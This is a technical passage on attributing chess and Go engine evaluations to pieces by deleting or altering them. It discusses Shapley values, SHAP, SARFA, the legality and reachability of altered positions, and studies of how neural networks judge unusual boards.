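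The same change to a board position can greatly alter one model's output and hardly affect another's. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program, on puzzles with a single winning move. They made a few hundred variants of each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They could almost always find a legal variant that cut the network's probability for the winning move from at least 50% to below 10% but hardly changed the output of a much smaller network. They searched for variants with this contrast, so typical changes have smaller effects.

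In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of positions one legal move apart. In each pair, the text strings recording the pieces' squares had a similarity score of at least 0.9 out of 1, but the evaluations by Stockfish, a leading chess engine, differed by at least 0.8 of a pawn.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues defined closeness between Go positions partly by the winning chances. They added one or two stones to a real position and accepted the result if a stronger program's estimate of those chances hardly changed. This works well for finding a program's mistakes, because the correct verdict stays the same, but it can't be used for attribution because it excludes every stone that substantially changes the winning chances.

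Hammersborg and Strümke's objection counts most against LIME, which gives more weight to altered inputs near the original. The Shapley formula doesn't require altered inputs to be close to the original, and it uses coalitions with nearly every piece missing. A large change in the output is also correct if the missing piece was decisive. But the objection means an analyst can't assume that a network evaluates a position accurately just because it differs from a familiar one by a single piece.

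### Six tests for an altered position

A *legal position* breaks no rule of the game as it stands. A *reachable position* is one that some sequence of legal moves from the start can produce. These are two of six properties that an analyst can check:

| Test | Question about the altered position |
|---|---|
| Processable | Does the model return an output for it? |
| Legal | Does it obey the rules as it stands? |
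| Reachable | Could a game have led to it? |
| Likely | Does it resemble positions from the games the model learned from? |
| Well judged | Is the model's output for it accurate? |
| Specific | Does it change only what the analyst is asking about? |

A position can pass any of these tests and fail another. Leela's network, for example, takes as input a stack of 8-by-8 grids, one for each type of piece and each player, and returns an output for any numbers in those grids, even if they put a knight and a bishop on the same square. Language models can fail on legal positions. Hu and colleagues had six of them evaluate positions without pawns, then rotated the boards by 180 degrees, which does not change who is winning. The models often gave no evaluation for the rotated boards, usually because they wrongly labeled them illegal.

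### Legality in chess, Go and Connect Four

Whether deleting a piece leaves a legal position depends on the game. In chess, suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and a pawn on e4, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. The pawn blocks the rook's line to the black king, so deleting it leaves Black in check on White's turn. That position is illegal because a player may not end a turn in check.

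This one illegal position affects the attributions of both pieces. If the kings always stay, the rook and pawn form four coalitions. Count a win for White as 1 and a draw as 0.5. With perfect play, White wins with both pieces and draws with the pawn alone or with only a king. The value of the rook alone depends on how the software handles the illegal position:

| Treatment of the position without the pawn | Value with only the rook | Attribution of the rook | Attribution of the pawn |
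|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as a draw | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Give Black the turn, which makes it legal | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Deleting stones from a legal Go position always leaves a legal position. In Go, players place stones on the points of a grid and capture a connected group of stones by filling its last *liberty*, an empty point next to it, so every group in a legal position has at least one liberty. Deleting a stone turns its point into a liberty for every group next to it, including each part of a group that the deletion splits. All other groups keep the liberties they had.

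In Connect Four, a disc drops to the lowest free cell in its column, so deleting a disc with others above it leaves them floating, which is impossible. Deleting the top disc in a column avoids this, but because players alternate, the disc counts no longer match whose turn it is.

### Reachable, likely and well-judged positions

A chess position can break no rule and still be unreachable in play. Suppose White has a king on g1 and rooks on a8 and e1, and Black has a king on e8, a knight on d8 and a bishop on e7, with Black to move. Deleting the knight and bishop, which shield the king, leaves Black in check from both rooks. This is allowed because it is Black's turn, but no single move by White could have opened both lines of attack. If one had been open already, Black would have been in check on White's turn, which the rules forbid. In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions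 with SHAP*, Spinnato (2025) explains engine evaluations by removing pieces, and acknowledges that many of the altered positions may be unreachable in play.

In Go, deleting stones always leaves a position that players could have reached, provided they may pass. They could have placed the remaining stones one by one, with one player passing whenever the other had to play again. Every position along the way is the final position with some stones missing, so it is legal by the argument above and no move captures anything.

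A reachable position may still be very unlikely. The chess starting position without White's queen is reachable, because a black knight could capture the queen and return home while White moves a knight back and forth. Competent players would not produce this position, so it is probably missing from the training data of a network trained on their games.

A model can also misjudge positions close to those in real games. Lan and colleagues built legal, reachable Go positions by adding moves to recorded games. The added stones gained nothing for either player. Two such stones were enough to make the networks of four leading programs, running without search, misjudge positions in over 90% of the games tried. When the programs searched with 50 simulations per move, they still misjudged positions in over 58% of the games. Amateur players checked the examples and agreed in 90% of cases that the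 program's move was obviously inferior. The programs date from 2022 or earlier. Because Lan and colleagues searched for failures, the percentages do not estimate how often a program misjudges a randomly altered position.

### Changing only one thing

A chess piece can attack, defend and block lines, and deleting it removes all of these effects at once. That works for measuring the piece's total effect, but not for isolating one of its roles. In the rook and pawn example, deleting the pawn removes a potential queen and also opens a line for the rook. The problem is milder in Go, where deleting a black stone also gives a liberty to any white group it touched.

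Litman ran into this difficulty while studying Maia 3, a chess network that imitates human players. He was looking for the layer at which the network settles on a knight fork, a move that attacks two valuable pieces at once, here the king and queen. The fork's score jumped at one particular layer in about 92% of cases. To test whether the jump depended on the fork, he deleted the queen and kept the knight's move. The jump remained at that layer in about 70% of cases. But the move still gave check, and in his example position it was checkmate, so deleting the queen did not produce an ordinary knight move for comparison.

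He then kept the queen and moved the king instead. He required that the new position be legal, that the king not defend the square where the knight landed, and that the knight's move not give check. The figure fell to 32%. Both changes removed the fork, but they left different threats on the board. Anyone using an altered position as a comparison should therefore check which threats remain as well as which were removed.

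### Parts of the input that are not on the board

Chess programs also need information that the pieces do not show, including whose turn it is and whether each side may still castle. If an analyst deletes a rook but leaves the right to castle with it, the input becomes inconsistent. Mirroring a position from left to right can cause the same problem, because it puts the kings on squares where standard castling is impossible. When Hu and colleagues did this, their software had to remove castling rights from 349 of 500 mirrored positions, so those positions were only approximately equivalent to the originals.

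Giving the other player the turn can make an illegal position legal, as in the rook example, but the turn itself has value. If the software changes the turn in some coalitions but not others, the difference between two coalitions combines the value of a piece with the value of having the move. Changing the turn also alters much of the input to Leela's network. Jenner and colleagues explain that the program rotates the board so that the player to move is always on the same side, and labels pieces as the player's own or the opponent's instead of white or black.

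Leela-type networks usually take earlier positions as input too. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Leela's input consists of 112 grids, including 12 for the pieces in the current position and 84 for the pieces in the seven positions before it. If an analyst deletes a knight only from the current board, it seems to have vanished during the last move. Deleting it from all eight boards avoids this but can create other contradictions. If the knight had captured a pawn three moves earlier, the pawn would now disappear with no piece to capture it.

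Hammersborg and Strümke noted that a network that takes earlier boards as input could make different predictions for the same board depending on the positions before it. An analyst can leave the earlier boards blank, fill them with copies of the current one or invent a plausible history. The software may also make this choice automatically. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 options* page, last updated in 2019, lists a setting that by default synthesises earlier boards when someone enters a non-standard position. Jenner and colleagues tried all three approaches and found that the output usually changed little, but in some cases changed a lot for reasons they could not identify.

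Jenner and colleagues solved the problem for their own work by training the network further until its output was the same with and without a history. The new version was as strong as the original. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) also uses this version, because it makes altered positions easier to generate. Its attributions may not apply to the original network. For the original, an analyst can calculate attributions with several histories and report how much they differ.

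A position's history can affect the game. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, and a network given only the current board has no information about how often that position has occurred.

### Search engines and bare networks

A chess engine that uses search can apply the rules to work out what follows from a legal position, however unusual. If White has a forced checkmate in three moves, a sufficiently thorough search will find it. A network without search has to produce its answer in one pass, by generalising from the positions it was trained on.

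Leela can run with or without search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that its network has a policy output, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value output, which predicts the result of the game. The full program uses both in a tree search, where the policy output guides which moves to explore and the value output evaluates the positions reached. These positions usually share whatever was unusual about the starting position. For example, if White starts without any pawns, White will have none in any later position. A misleading policy output can also steer the search away from the best move, which is how Lan and colleagues explain one of the failures at 50 simulations.

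*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compared Leela's evaluations of 200,000 pairs of equivalent positions, made by rotating or reflecting pawnless boards. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the two evaluations differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of pairs and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When the two differ, at least one must be wrong. Across the paper's experiments, eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

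This is useful evidence about attribution because deleting pieces creates many positions that resemble pawnless boards. Most discrepancies were small compared with the value of a decisive piece, but they could change the ranking of pieces with similar attributions. A program can also be consistent without being accurate, because it can make the same mistake on both boards.

Stockfish was consistent on average, but it also failed some of the consistency checks. Hu and colleagues summarise more recent work that found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper. For each position, the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth.

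Deep search makes the coalition values describe chess more reliably, because it brings the engine's evaluation closer to the position's true value. This also means the attributions reveal less about what the engine's network has learned. Someone who wants to explain the network itself has to run it without search, and its errors on unusual positions then affect the attributions.

### Chess networks on unusual positions

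In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how well a bare network copes with such positions. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move from the current board. They first removed every training position that had more pieces of one type than a side starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on the same colour of square. They then tested the network on these and other unusual boards:

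| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Kings with 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

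The network learned to apply the rules beyond its training data. Its only illegal moves on the unusual puzzles were with pinned pieces, which have to keep shielding their own king. It made such a move in 4 of the 342 puzzle positions that had a pinned piece.

The network's choice of move was less reliable. It did almost as well on the unusual puzzles as on ordinary ones, so it can judge a position well even if the position was absent from training. But puzzles have one clearly best move, and it agreed with Stockfish much less often in the unusual game positions. Opening positions allow many good moves, so 22.7% agreement does not mean that the other moves were mistakes. The same caution applies to the boards full of knights, where White may have many ways to win, though the network's choice was among Stockfish's top ten moves only 13.8% of the time. Some of these boards could not occur in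 a real game because they have more than ten white knights, and White starts with two and can add at most eight by promoting pawns.

Chess960 keeps the ordinary rules of movement but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. Studies from 2025 differ on how well chess transformers handle it. On the playing site Lichess, Mészáros and colleagues' network was rated 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Against weakened versions of Stockfish, however, it was 115 rating points above the third-weakest version in standard chess and 124 points below it in Chess960, even though full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised patterns and so get weaker in Chess960 too, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. The Stockfish results are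 therefore better evidence of how the network's own play changed.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, are more negative about another transformer of the same size, concluding that it relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on standard chess to detect six strategic ideas, such as a well-placed knight, from the network's internal activity. They then tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled. Accuracy fell for every idea and every type of probe. The paper's summary gives the drop as 10–20%, but the detailed results range from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

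The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A probe can fail because it learned some peculiarity of the standard positions, even if the network represents the same idea in both kinds of chess. A network can also choose good moves without representing human ideas. Lomasov and colleagues also report that their network's playing strength falls from 2750 in standard chess to nearer amateur level in Chess960. This drop fits Mészáros and colleagues' games against Stockfish better than their Lichess ratings, but the networks differ too much in strength for a direct comparison.

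The two studies test unfamiliar arrangements and extra pieces, but deletion mostly creates boards with too few pieces. They also examine moves and internal activity, while many attributions explain a predicted result. To fill these gaps for a particular network, an analyst can compare its value output with a deep engine search on a sample of the altered positions.

### Ways of taking a piece away

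Deletion is only one of the changes available. The rook and pawn example shows how the options differ when White is to move:

| Change to the pawn on e4 | Effect |
|---|---|
| Delete it | Illegal, because the rook now checks the king |
| Move it to a4 | Illegal for the same reason |
| Move it to e5 | Legal, with the pawn closer to promotion |
| Replace it with a white knight | Legal, with a stronger piece blocking the rook |
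| Hide what kind of piece it is | The line stays blocked, but the possible moves are unclear |

Moving a piece to another square measures how much its original square matters while keeping the material the same. The result depends on the new square, so an analyst can average over all the empty squares that give a legal position. This doesn't measure the piece's value, because the piece stays on the board.

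Substituting one piece for another keeps the square occupied and leaves most blocked lines blocked. It measures the difference between two pieces, much as a fixed baseline measures the difference between two values. Replacing a rook with a pawn, for example, shows how much more the rook contributes than a pawn would. But the new piece can also create threats, as when a knight replaces the e4 pawn and attacks squares that the pawn did not.

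Hiding a piece's identity while showing that its square is occupied avoids inventing a replacement. Wäldchen and colleagues trained Connect Four agents with colours hidden in this way so that the agents would always know which moves were legal. They note that the approach also works for Go and Hex but not for chess or checkers, where legal moves depend on the type and colour of the pieces. Go has exceptions, because common rules forbid players from filling their own group's last liberty without capturing anything, and recognising such a move requires knowing the colours nearby.

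Real positions without the piece are legal, reachable and similar to the model's training data, but they usually differ from the original in other ways too. Most middlegames without a white queen also lack a black queen, because players usually trade them. A comparison with those games would make White's queen look almost worthless. Like a conditional Shapley value, this comparison measures how much knowing that the queen is present helps predict the result in ordinary play. A player who asks what the queen contributes to this position usually wants everything else, including Black's queen, to stay on the board.

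## Explaining chess and Go by removing pieces

Spinnato applies SHAP to chess by treating every piece except the kings as a feature. For each coalition, he removes the other features from the board and evaluates the remaining position with an engine. Chess players do a rough version of this when they imagine a position without a certain piece, and several training manuals recommend it.

### From an engine score to an attribution

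Engines usually score a position in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn, with positive scores favouring White. These scores have no upper limit, and a forced checkmate counts as some arbitrary large number that would swamp any average. Spinnato therefore converts the score $s$ to a number between 0 and 1, using a formula from Lichess:

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368\,s}}$$

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, an advantage of one pawn becomes 0.59, and an advantage of five pawns becomes 0.86. $p$ makes more sense as White's expected result, with a draw counting as half a win, than as the probability that White wins, which is what Spinnato calls it. A position with only the two kings gets 0.5, although neither side can win.

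The coalition value $v(S)$ is $p$ for the board with only the kings and the pieces in $S$, keeping the original side to move and castling rights. The baseline is less controversial than in most uses of SHAP because the empty coalition is always a draw, so the base value of 0.5 follows from the rules of chess and needs no background data.

In Spinnato's smallest example, White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6, and White is to move. The three features form eight coalitions:

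| Pieces besides the kings | Coalition value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| Rook e3 | 0.980 |
| Rook e4 | 0.983 |
| Queen | 0.017 |
| Both rooks | 0.997 |
| Rook e3 and queen | 0.283 |
| Rook e4 and queen | 0.277 |
| All three | 0.500 |

For the rook on e3, the Shapley formula gives

$$\tfrac13(0.980-0.500)+\tfrac16(0.997-0.983)+\tfrac16(0.283-0.017)+\tfrac13(0.500-0.277)=0.28$$

The other rook also gets 0.28 and the queen gets −0.56, so the attributions cancel and the position is level.

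Positions with more pieces require sampling. Spinnato let Stockfish 17.1 search the original position for five seconds and each altered one for 0.1 seconds, with at most 10,000 altered positions per board. He puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, which form 16,384 coalitions and took around five minutes on a laptop. The starting position has 30 such pieces, so 10,000 evaluations allow about 167 comparisons per piece if each comparison takes two evaluations. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 0.02, which is too large to distinguish a slightly useful pawn from a useless one. Limiting the search by time also makes the result depend on the computer, since a faster machine searches deeper.

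### What the conversion and the repairs change

Converting the score to $p$ changes how Shapley values divide credit. If an engine only added 500 centipawns for a rook and 900 for a queen, the Shapley values of its raw score would be 500 and 900, whatever other pieces White had. If White had only these two pieces, computing the values from $p$ instead would give 0.20 for the rook and 0.30 for the queen. Both numbers would shrink as White got more material, because a side that is already winning gains little from another piece.

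Engine scores may already have some of this flattening built in. In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) deleted single pieces from positions in grandmaster games and recorded how much Stockfish 17's score changed, collecting over 12 million values in one of their two datasets. The median effect of deleting a rook was 3.77 times that of deleting a pawn, and the median effect of deleting a queen was 5.14 times. Players traditionally count a rook as five pawns and a queen as nine or ten. Tang and colleagues suspect the ratios are lower because Stockfish's scores are calibrated to the chances of winning, drawing and losing, so further losses matter less once a side is a knight or bishop down. If they are right, Spinnato's formula flattens the scores a second time.

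Keeping both kings on the board avoids meaningless positions, but it means the kings get no attribution. Spinnato illustrates this limitation with a game between Khismatullin and Eljanov in which White's best move was a quiet king move, yet the method can't give that king any credit. The king's position still affects every other piece's attribution, since a rook that checks a king on one square may do nothing against a king on another.

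If a coalition leaves an illegal position, Spinnato gives the other player the turn. If the position is still invalid, he assigns it 0.5, which treats an unknown value as a draw even if one side has an extra queen. This default could be common in early positions because Spinnato's coalitions keep the original castling rights. If the software rejects a board that has the right to castle but no rook for it, switching the turn does not help. Most of his examples are endgames, where this problem does not arise.

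Tang and colleagues skip illegal deletions instead. Partly for this reason, about 1% of their values are missing, and they did not check whether the gaps bias the results. The gaps are unlikely to be random, because they affect pieces that shield a king. In one of their examples, from the tiebreaks of the 2023 world championship match, the rook that Black has just moved to g6 has no value. The move is annotated with an exclamation mark, the sign for a strong move.

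### A pawn that helps the opponent

In one of Spinnato's examples, White is to move and has a king on c4, a queen on a8, a rook on f3 and a pawn on f4. Black has a king on f7, a queen on g1, a rook on d7 and four pawns. Black is winning, and White's expected result is 0.03. Switching the turn leads to an attribution of −0.16 for White's pawn on f4, which means that the pawn helps Black.

The pawn blocks the rook's line to the black king. Without the pawn, Black would be in check on White's turn, so the software gives Black the move. The position is then checkmate, because White's queen covers the back rank and no black piece can block the check. The attribution therefore reflects a real feature of the position, a mating line that White's own pawn obstructs.

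Its size is harder to interpret. Switching the turn is like giving White a free move that removes the pawn, which no legal move can do. As in the earlier example of a rook and a pawn, the switch mixes the effect of the pawn with the effect of the turn, here in the half of all orders where the rook is added first.

Deleting the pawn from the full board raises White's expected result from 0.03 to 1, a change six times as large as the attribution. Spinnato warns that a Shapley value is an average over many boards, so it does not equal this change or show which move to play. The average gives as much total weight to boards with no other pieces as to boards with all of them. Tang and colleagues wrongly describe Spinnato's definition as the change in evaluation with and without the piece, which is their own measure.

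The same averaging complicates his example of a trapped rook. A black rook hemmed in by pawns gets −0.32, while a freer white rook gets 0.56. The difference is in the expected direction, but each surrounding pawn is absent in half the comparisons, so the −0.32 combines the values of a trapped rook and one that has escaped.

### A pinned queen and a comparison of engines

In another example, White has a king on g7, queen on c7 and bishop on f3, and Black has a king on a8, rook on a7 and queen on b7, with White to move. The bishop pins the black queen, which can't leave the diagonal without exposing its king. The black queen also pins the white one. Spinnato's attributions are 0.58 for the white queen, 0.41 for the bishop, −0.27 for the black rook and −0.23 for the black queen. He suggests the low value of Black's queen can help a beginner notice the pin.

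There are only 16 coalitions, so it is possible to work out the result of perfect play in each and calculate the attributions exactly. Counting a win for White as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0 gives

| Piece | Spinnato's attribution | With perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| White queen | 0.58 | 7/12, or 0.583 |
| White bishop | 0.41 | 5/12, or 0.417 |
| Black rook | −0.27 | −1/4 |
| Black queen | −0.23 | −1/4 |

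The engine-based values are close to the exact ones, which suggests that the sampling and short searches add little error, at least on a board this small. But the black queen ties with the rook under perfect play, so its last place in Spinnato's ranking comes from the engine's scores or the sampling. It is still unusual for a queen to be worth no more than a rook. The attribution alone does not establish that the pin is the reason, because either black piece is enough to beat a bare king, so the two share credit. Moving the bishop off the diagonal and repeating the calculation would test this more directly.

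Three of the 16 coalitions needed a change of turn. In a fourth, with only the bishop and the black rook, both kings are in check, so no choice of turn makes the position legal and the default of 0.5 applies. That happens to be reasonable, since a rook against a bishop is usually a draw.

Spinnato also compares two engines on a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish's evaluation converts to 0.91 for White and Leela's to 0.67. A white rook on f6 gets 0.41 from Stockfish and 0.35 from Leela, and a black queen on h8 gets −0.30 and −0.35. He concludes that the rook is much more important than the queen in Stockfish's evaluation but about equally important in Leela's.

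Part of the difference may come from the scales. As *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* explains, Stockfish reports centipawns, while Leela's evaluations run from −1 to 1. Applying the Lichess formula to Leela's output requires converting it to centipawns first, and a different conversion would change every attribution. The two programs also examine positions at very different speeds, so equal time does not give them equal search. The position has 16 pieces besides the kings, which is more than Spinnato's own limit, and he gives no sampling errors for differences of 0.05 or 0.06. Repeating the calculation with several random seeds and search lengths would show whether the engines' attributions really differ for these pieces.

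### Two rooks and two bishops

Shapley values can leave out something a player would want to know even when they are computed exactly and every position is legal. In the next two positions, White's king is on e1, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. White also has rooks on a1 and h1 in the first position, and bishops on c1 and f1, on squares of opposite colours, in the second. Black can't capture any of these pieces on the next move.

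One rook is enough to force checkmate. One bishop is not, but two bishops on opposite colours are. Anyone can confirm these results with python-chess, a programming library that looks up endgames in databases of perfect play. The coalition values are

| Pieces kept | Rooks | Bishops |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either one | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each piece arrives first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so

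$$\phi_{\text{rook}}=\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

$$\phi_{\text{bishop}}=\tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.25$$

All four pieces get the same attribution. Yet White can lose a rook and still win, but losing a bishop turns the win into a draw. A player deciding what to sacrifice needs to know the effect of removing a single piece, which is 0 for a rook and 0.5 for a bishop.

Single deletions have the opposite weakness and give both rooks zero, like the parties in the parliament example. The two measures together describe the position well, and so does an *interaction* term, which measures how far the value of a pair exceeds what its members contribute separately:

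$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$$

It equals −0.5 for the rooks, which can replace each other, and +0.5 for the bishops, which need each other. Computing it takes no extra engine runs if all the coalition values are already available. Spinnato suggests that future work delete groups of pieces, mainly to save time. Grouping would also help with this problem, because a pair of rooks treated as one feature gets 0.5, the full credit for the win.

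### SARFA and the reasons for a move

A player often wants to know why an engine chose a particular move, but a piece can be important to the engine's evaluation and irrelevant to that choice. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a position where Stockfish plays a bishop to b6, trapping Black's rook and queen. A white knight matters to the move because it protects the bishop there. White's queen plays no part in the move, but deleting it makes every move much worse, so two methods from 2018 mark it as important. The method by Samuel Greydanus and colleagues measures changes in the overall evaluation or in the probabilities of all moves, and the method by Rahul Iyer and colleagues measures the drop in the chosen move's score.

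Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), removes one piece at a time and compares the scores of the available moves. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the engine's score for playing move $a$ in position $s$, let $\hat a$ be the move it chose, and let $s'$ be the position without the piece. The method turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

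The difference $\Delta p$ measures *specificity*. It is large if deleting the piece lowers the chosen move's value more than the alternatives' values, and zero if all the values fall by the same amount.

*Relevance* concerns the other moves. SARFA calculates their shares again without the chosen move,

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'\neq\hat a} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

and measures how much these shares change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

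$$D_{KL}=\sum_{a\neq\hat a}P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}$$

If the alternatives keep their relative merits, $K$ is 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low whenever either part is low:

$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Suppose an engine can choose among three moves with scores of 3, 1 and 1, and picks the one worth 3. Three deletions might have these effects:

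| Piece deleted | New scores | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A queen that helps every move equally | −2, −4, −4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A knight that supports the chosen move | 1, 1, 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| A pawn that prevents the second move from working | 3, 4, 1 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The queen is excluded, as intended. Specificity alone would rank the pawn above the knight, but the relevance term narrowly reverses that order. The result also depends on the unit of the scores. In centipawns, the original scores would be 300, 100 and 100, and the chosen move would have a share of almost 1.

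Whether the pawn should lose credit is debatable. Puri and colleagues discuss a similar pawn in the bishop example. Removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive, and they call it irrelevant to the move played. But in the table, the second move is worth 4 once the pawn is deleted, so the engine switches to it. A reader can ignore the pawn when asking what makes the chosen move work, but not when asking why the engine chose it over the second move.

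Deleting a piece also changes which moves are legal. SARFA compares only the moves that are legal both before and after the deletion, so it misses any new move that the deletion allows, even if that move is the best on the board. If the deleted piece is the one that makes the move being explained, $Q(s',\hat a)$ does not exist. Yet one of the published maps, for a queen sacrifice, highlights the queen, so the software must use a rule that is not in the formulas. Like Tang and colleagues, Puri and colleagues skip deletions that lead to an illegal position.

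Deleting a stone in Go never breaks the rules, but it opens a new point to play on, and SARFA ignores moves there. Puri and colleagues applied SARFA to MiniGo, a program trained in the style of AlphaGo, in a position where four white stones threaten three black ones in a corner. Black replies with a move that begins to surround the four. SARFA highlights the four white stones and the black stones near them, Greydanus's method highlights almost every stone, and Iyer's highlights only a few. The SARFA map matches a sensible human account of the move. But this is only one position, and nobody checked whether MiniGo's choice depended on those stones.

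SARFA deletes one piece at a time, so when two knights both protect a bishop's square, each can get a score near zero because the other still protects it. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring combinations of pieces is a limitation. They also point out that deleting pieces can't show the importance of an empty square, even though a move often works because a line is open.

### What the puzzle study measured

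Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people. They gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with ratings between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of strong club players. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of the three methods:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 71.0 seconds |
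| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.3 seconds |

The paper's text describes Iyer's maps as marginally better than no map, but in its results, players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with the maps as without them, and took longer. The paper reports no error bars. If the 600 attempts were split evenly, each percentage would rest on about 150 attempts, and the standard error of SARFA's 16-point gain would be about 5 points. It would probably be somewhat larger because attempts by the same player are not independent. The improvement is still probably real for these players and puzzles.

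SARFA's maps could help players solve puzzles without being *faithful*, meaning that they reflect what Stockfish uses to choose a move. Each map explains the engine's move, which in a puzzle is normally the solution, so a map that highlights the pieces involved gives the player a hint. A chess teacher could draw equally helpful maps without running Stockfish, and comparing these with SARFA's would have been valuable. If the teacher's maps had helped players as much, the study would have shown that good hints are useful regardless of their source.

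The poor results for the other methods don't prove that those maps are unfaithful either. Iyer's method measures how far the score of the chosen move falls when a piece is removed. White's queen does affect that score, so highlighting it can be accurate even if it doesn't help anyone solve the puzzle. The low percentages do show that players pay attention to the maps and that a distracting map can be worse than none, which matters for anyone who puts attributions into a training tool.

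A further test used 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA agreed with the experts more closely than the two earlier methods did. Its area under the curve was 0.92, meaning a randomly chosen important piece scored higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one 92% of the time. The harmonic mean also worked better than either of its parts alone or the other combinations Puri and colleagues tried.

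Agreement with experts is slightly better evidence about the engine than success at puzzles. When only one line of play wins, a strong engine that finds it must in some way respond to the pieces that make it work, and experts can usually identify those pieces. This reasoning is weaker in ordinary positions, where an engine may choose a move for reasons no expert would list. A method could also get a perfect score by copying expert opinion without running the engine. A later chess benchmark avoids this problem by using a model for which something close to the correct explanation is known.

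Puri and colleagues also removed a random piece that the experts had considered unimportant and recalculated the maps. The agreement stayed at 0.92, both in this test and when they removed pieces that SARFA itself had scored as unimportant. So the maps are robust to irrelevant changes like these. A more direct test of faithfulness would have been to check whether Stockfish still played the same move.

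### Concepts instead of pieces

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) calculated Shapley values for the chess engine Stockfish 14.1 without deleting any pieces. They used 13 concepts as features, including material, mobility, king safety and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop from advancing). Stockfish 14.1 has a hand-written evaluation function that scores each concept and adds up the scores. It also has a neural network that evaluates positions without these formulas. Pálsson and Björnsson wanted to know how much of the network's evaluations the concepts could explain.

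They took 100,000 positions from a dataset generated by Leela, calculated all 13 concepts for each one, and ran the network on the unaltered boards. A linear model then predicted the network's output from the concepts. For a set of concepts $S$, the coalition value is the share of the variation that the linear model explains when it can use only those concepts:

$$v(S)=1-\frac{\sum_x\big(f(x)-g_S(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x\big(f(x)-\bar f\,\big)^2}$$

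Here $f(x)$ is the network's evaluation of position $x$, $\bar f$ is its average, and $g_S$ is the best linear model that uses the concepts in $S$. Removing a concept means refitting the linear model without it, so the network never receives an illegal or unlikely position. The evaluations come from the network without search, so they are evidence of what it has learned.

The largest Shapley values were

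| Concept | Neural network | Hand-written function |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (how easy an advantage is to convert) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance (bonuses for combinations such as two bishops) | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |

The 13 values for the hand-written function add up to 1, as they should because that function is the sum of the concepts. The network's values add up to about 0.75. By the efficiency axiom, the linear model should then explain about 75% of the variation, but the paper reports that it explains less than 50%. The two figures can't describe the same fit, so the values are safer to use as a ranking than as exact shares.

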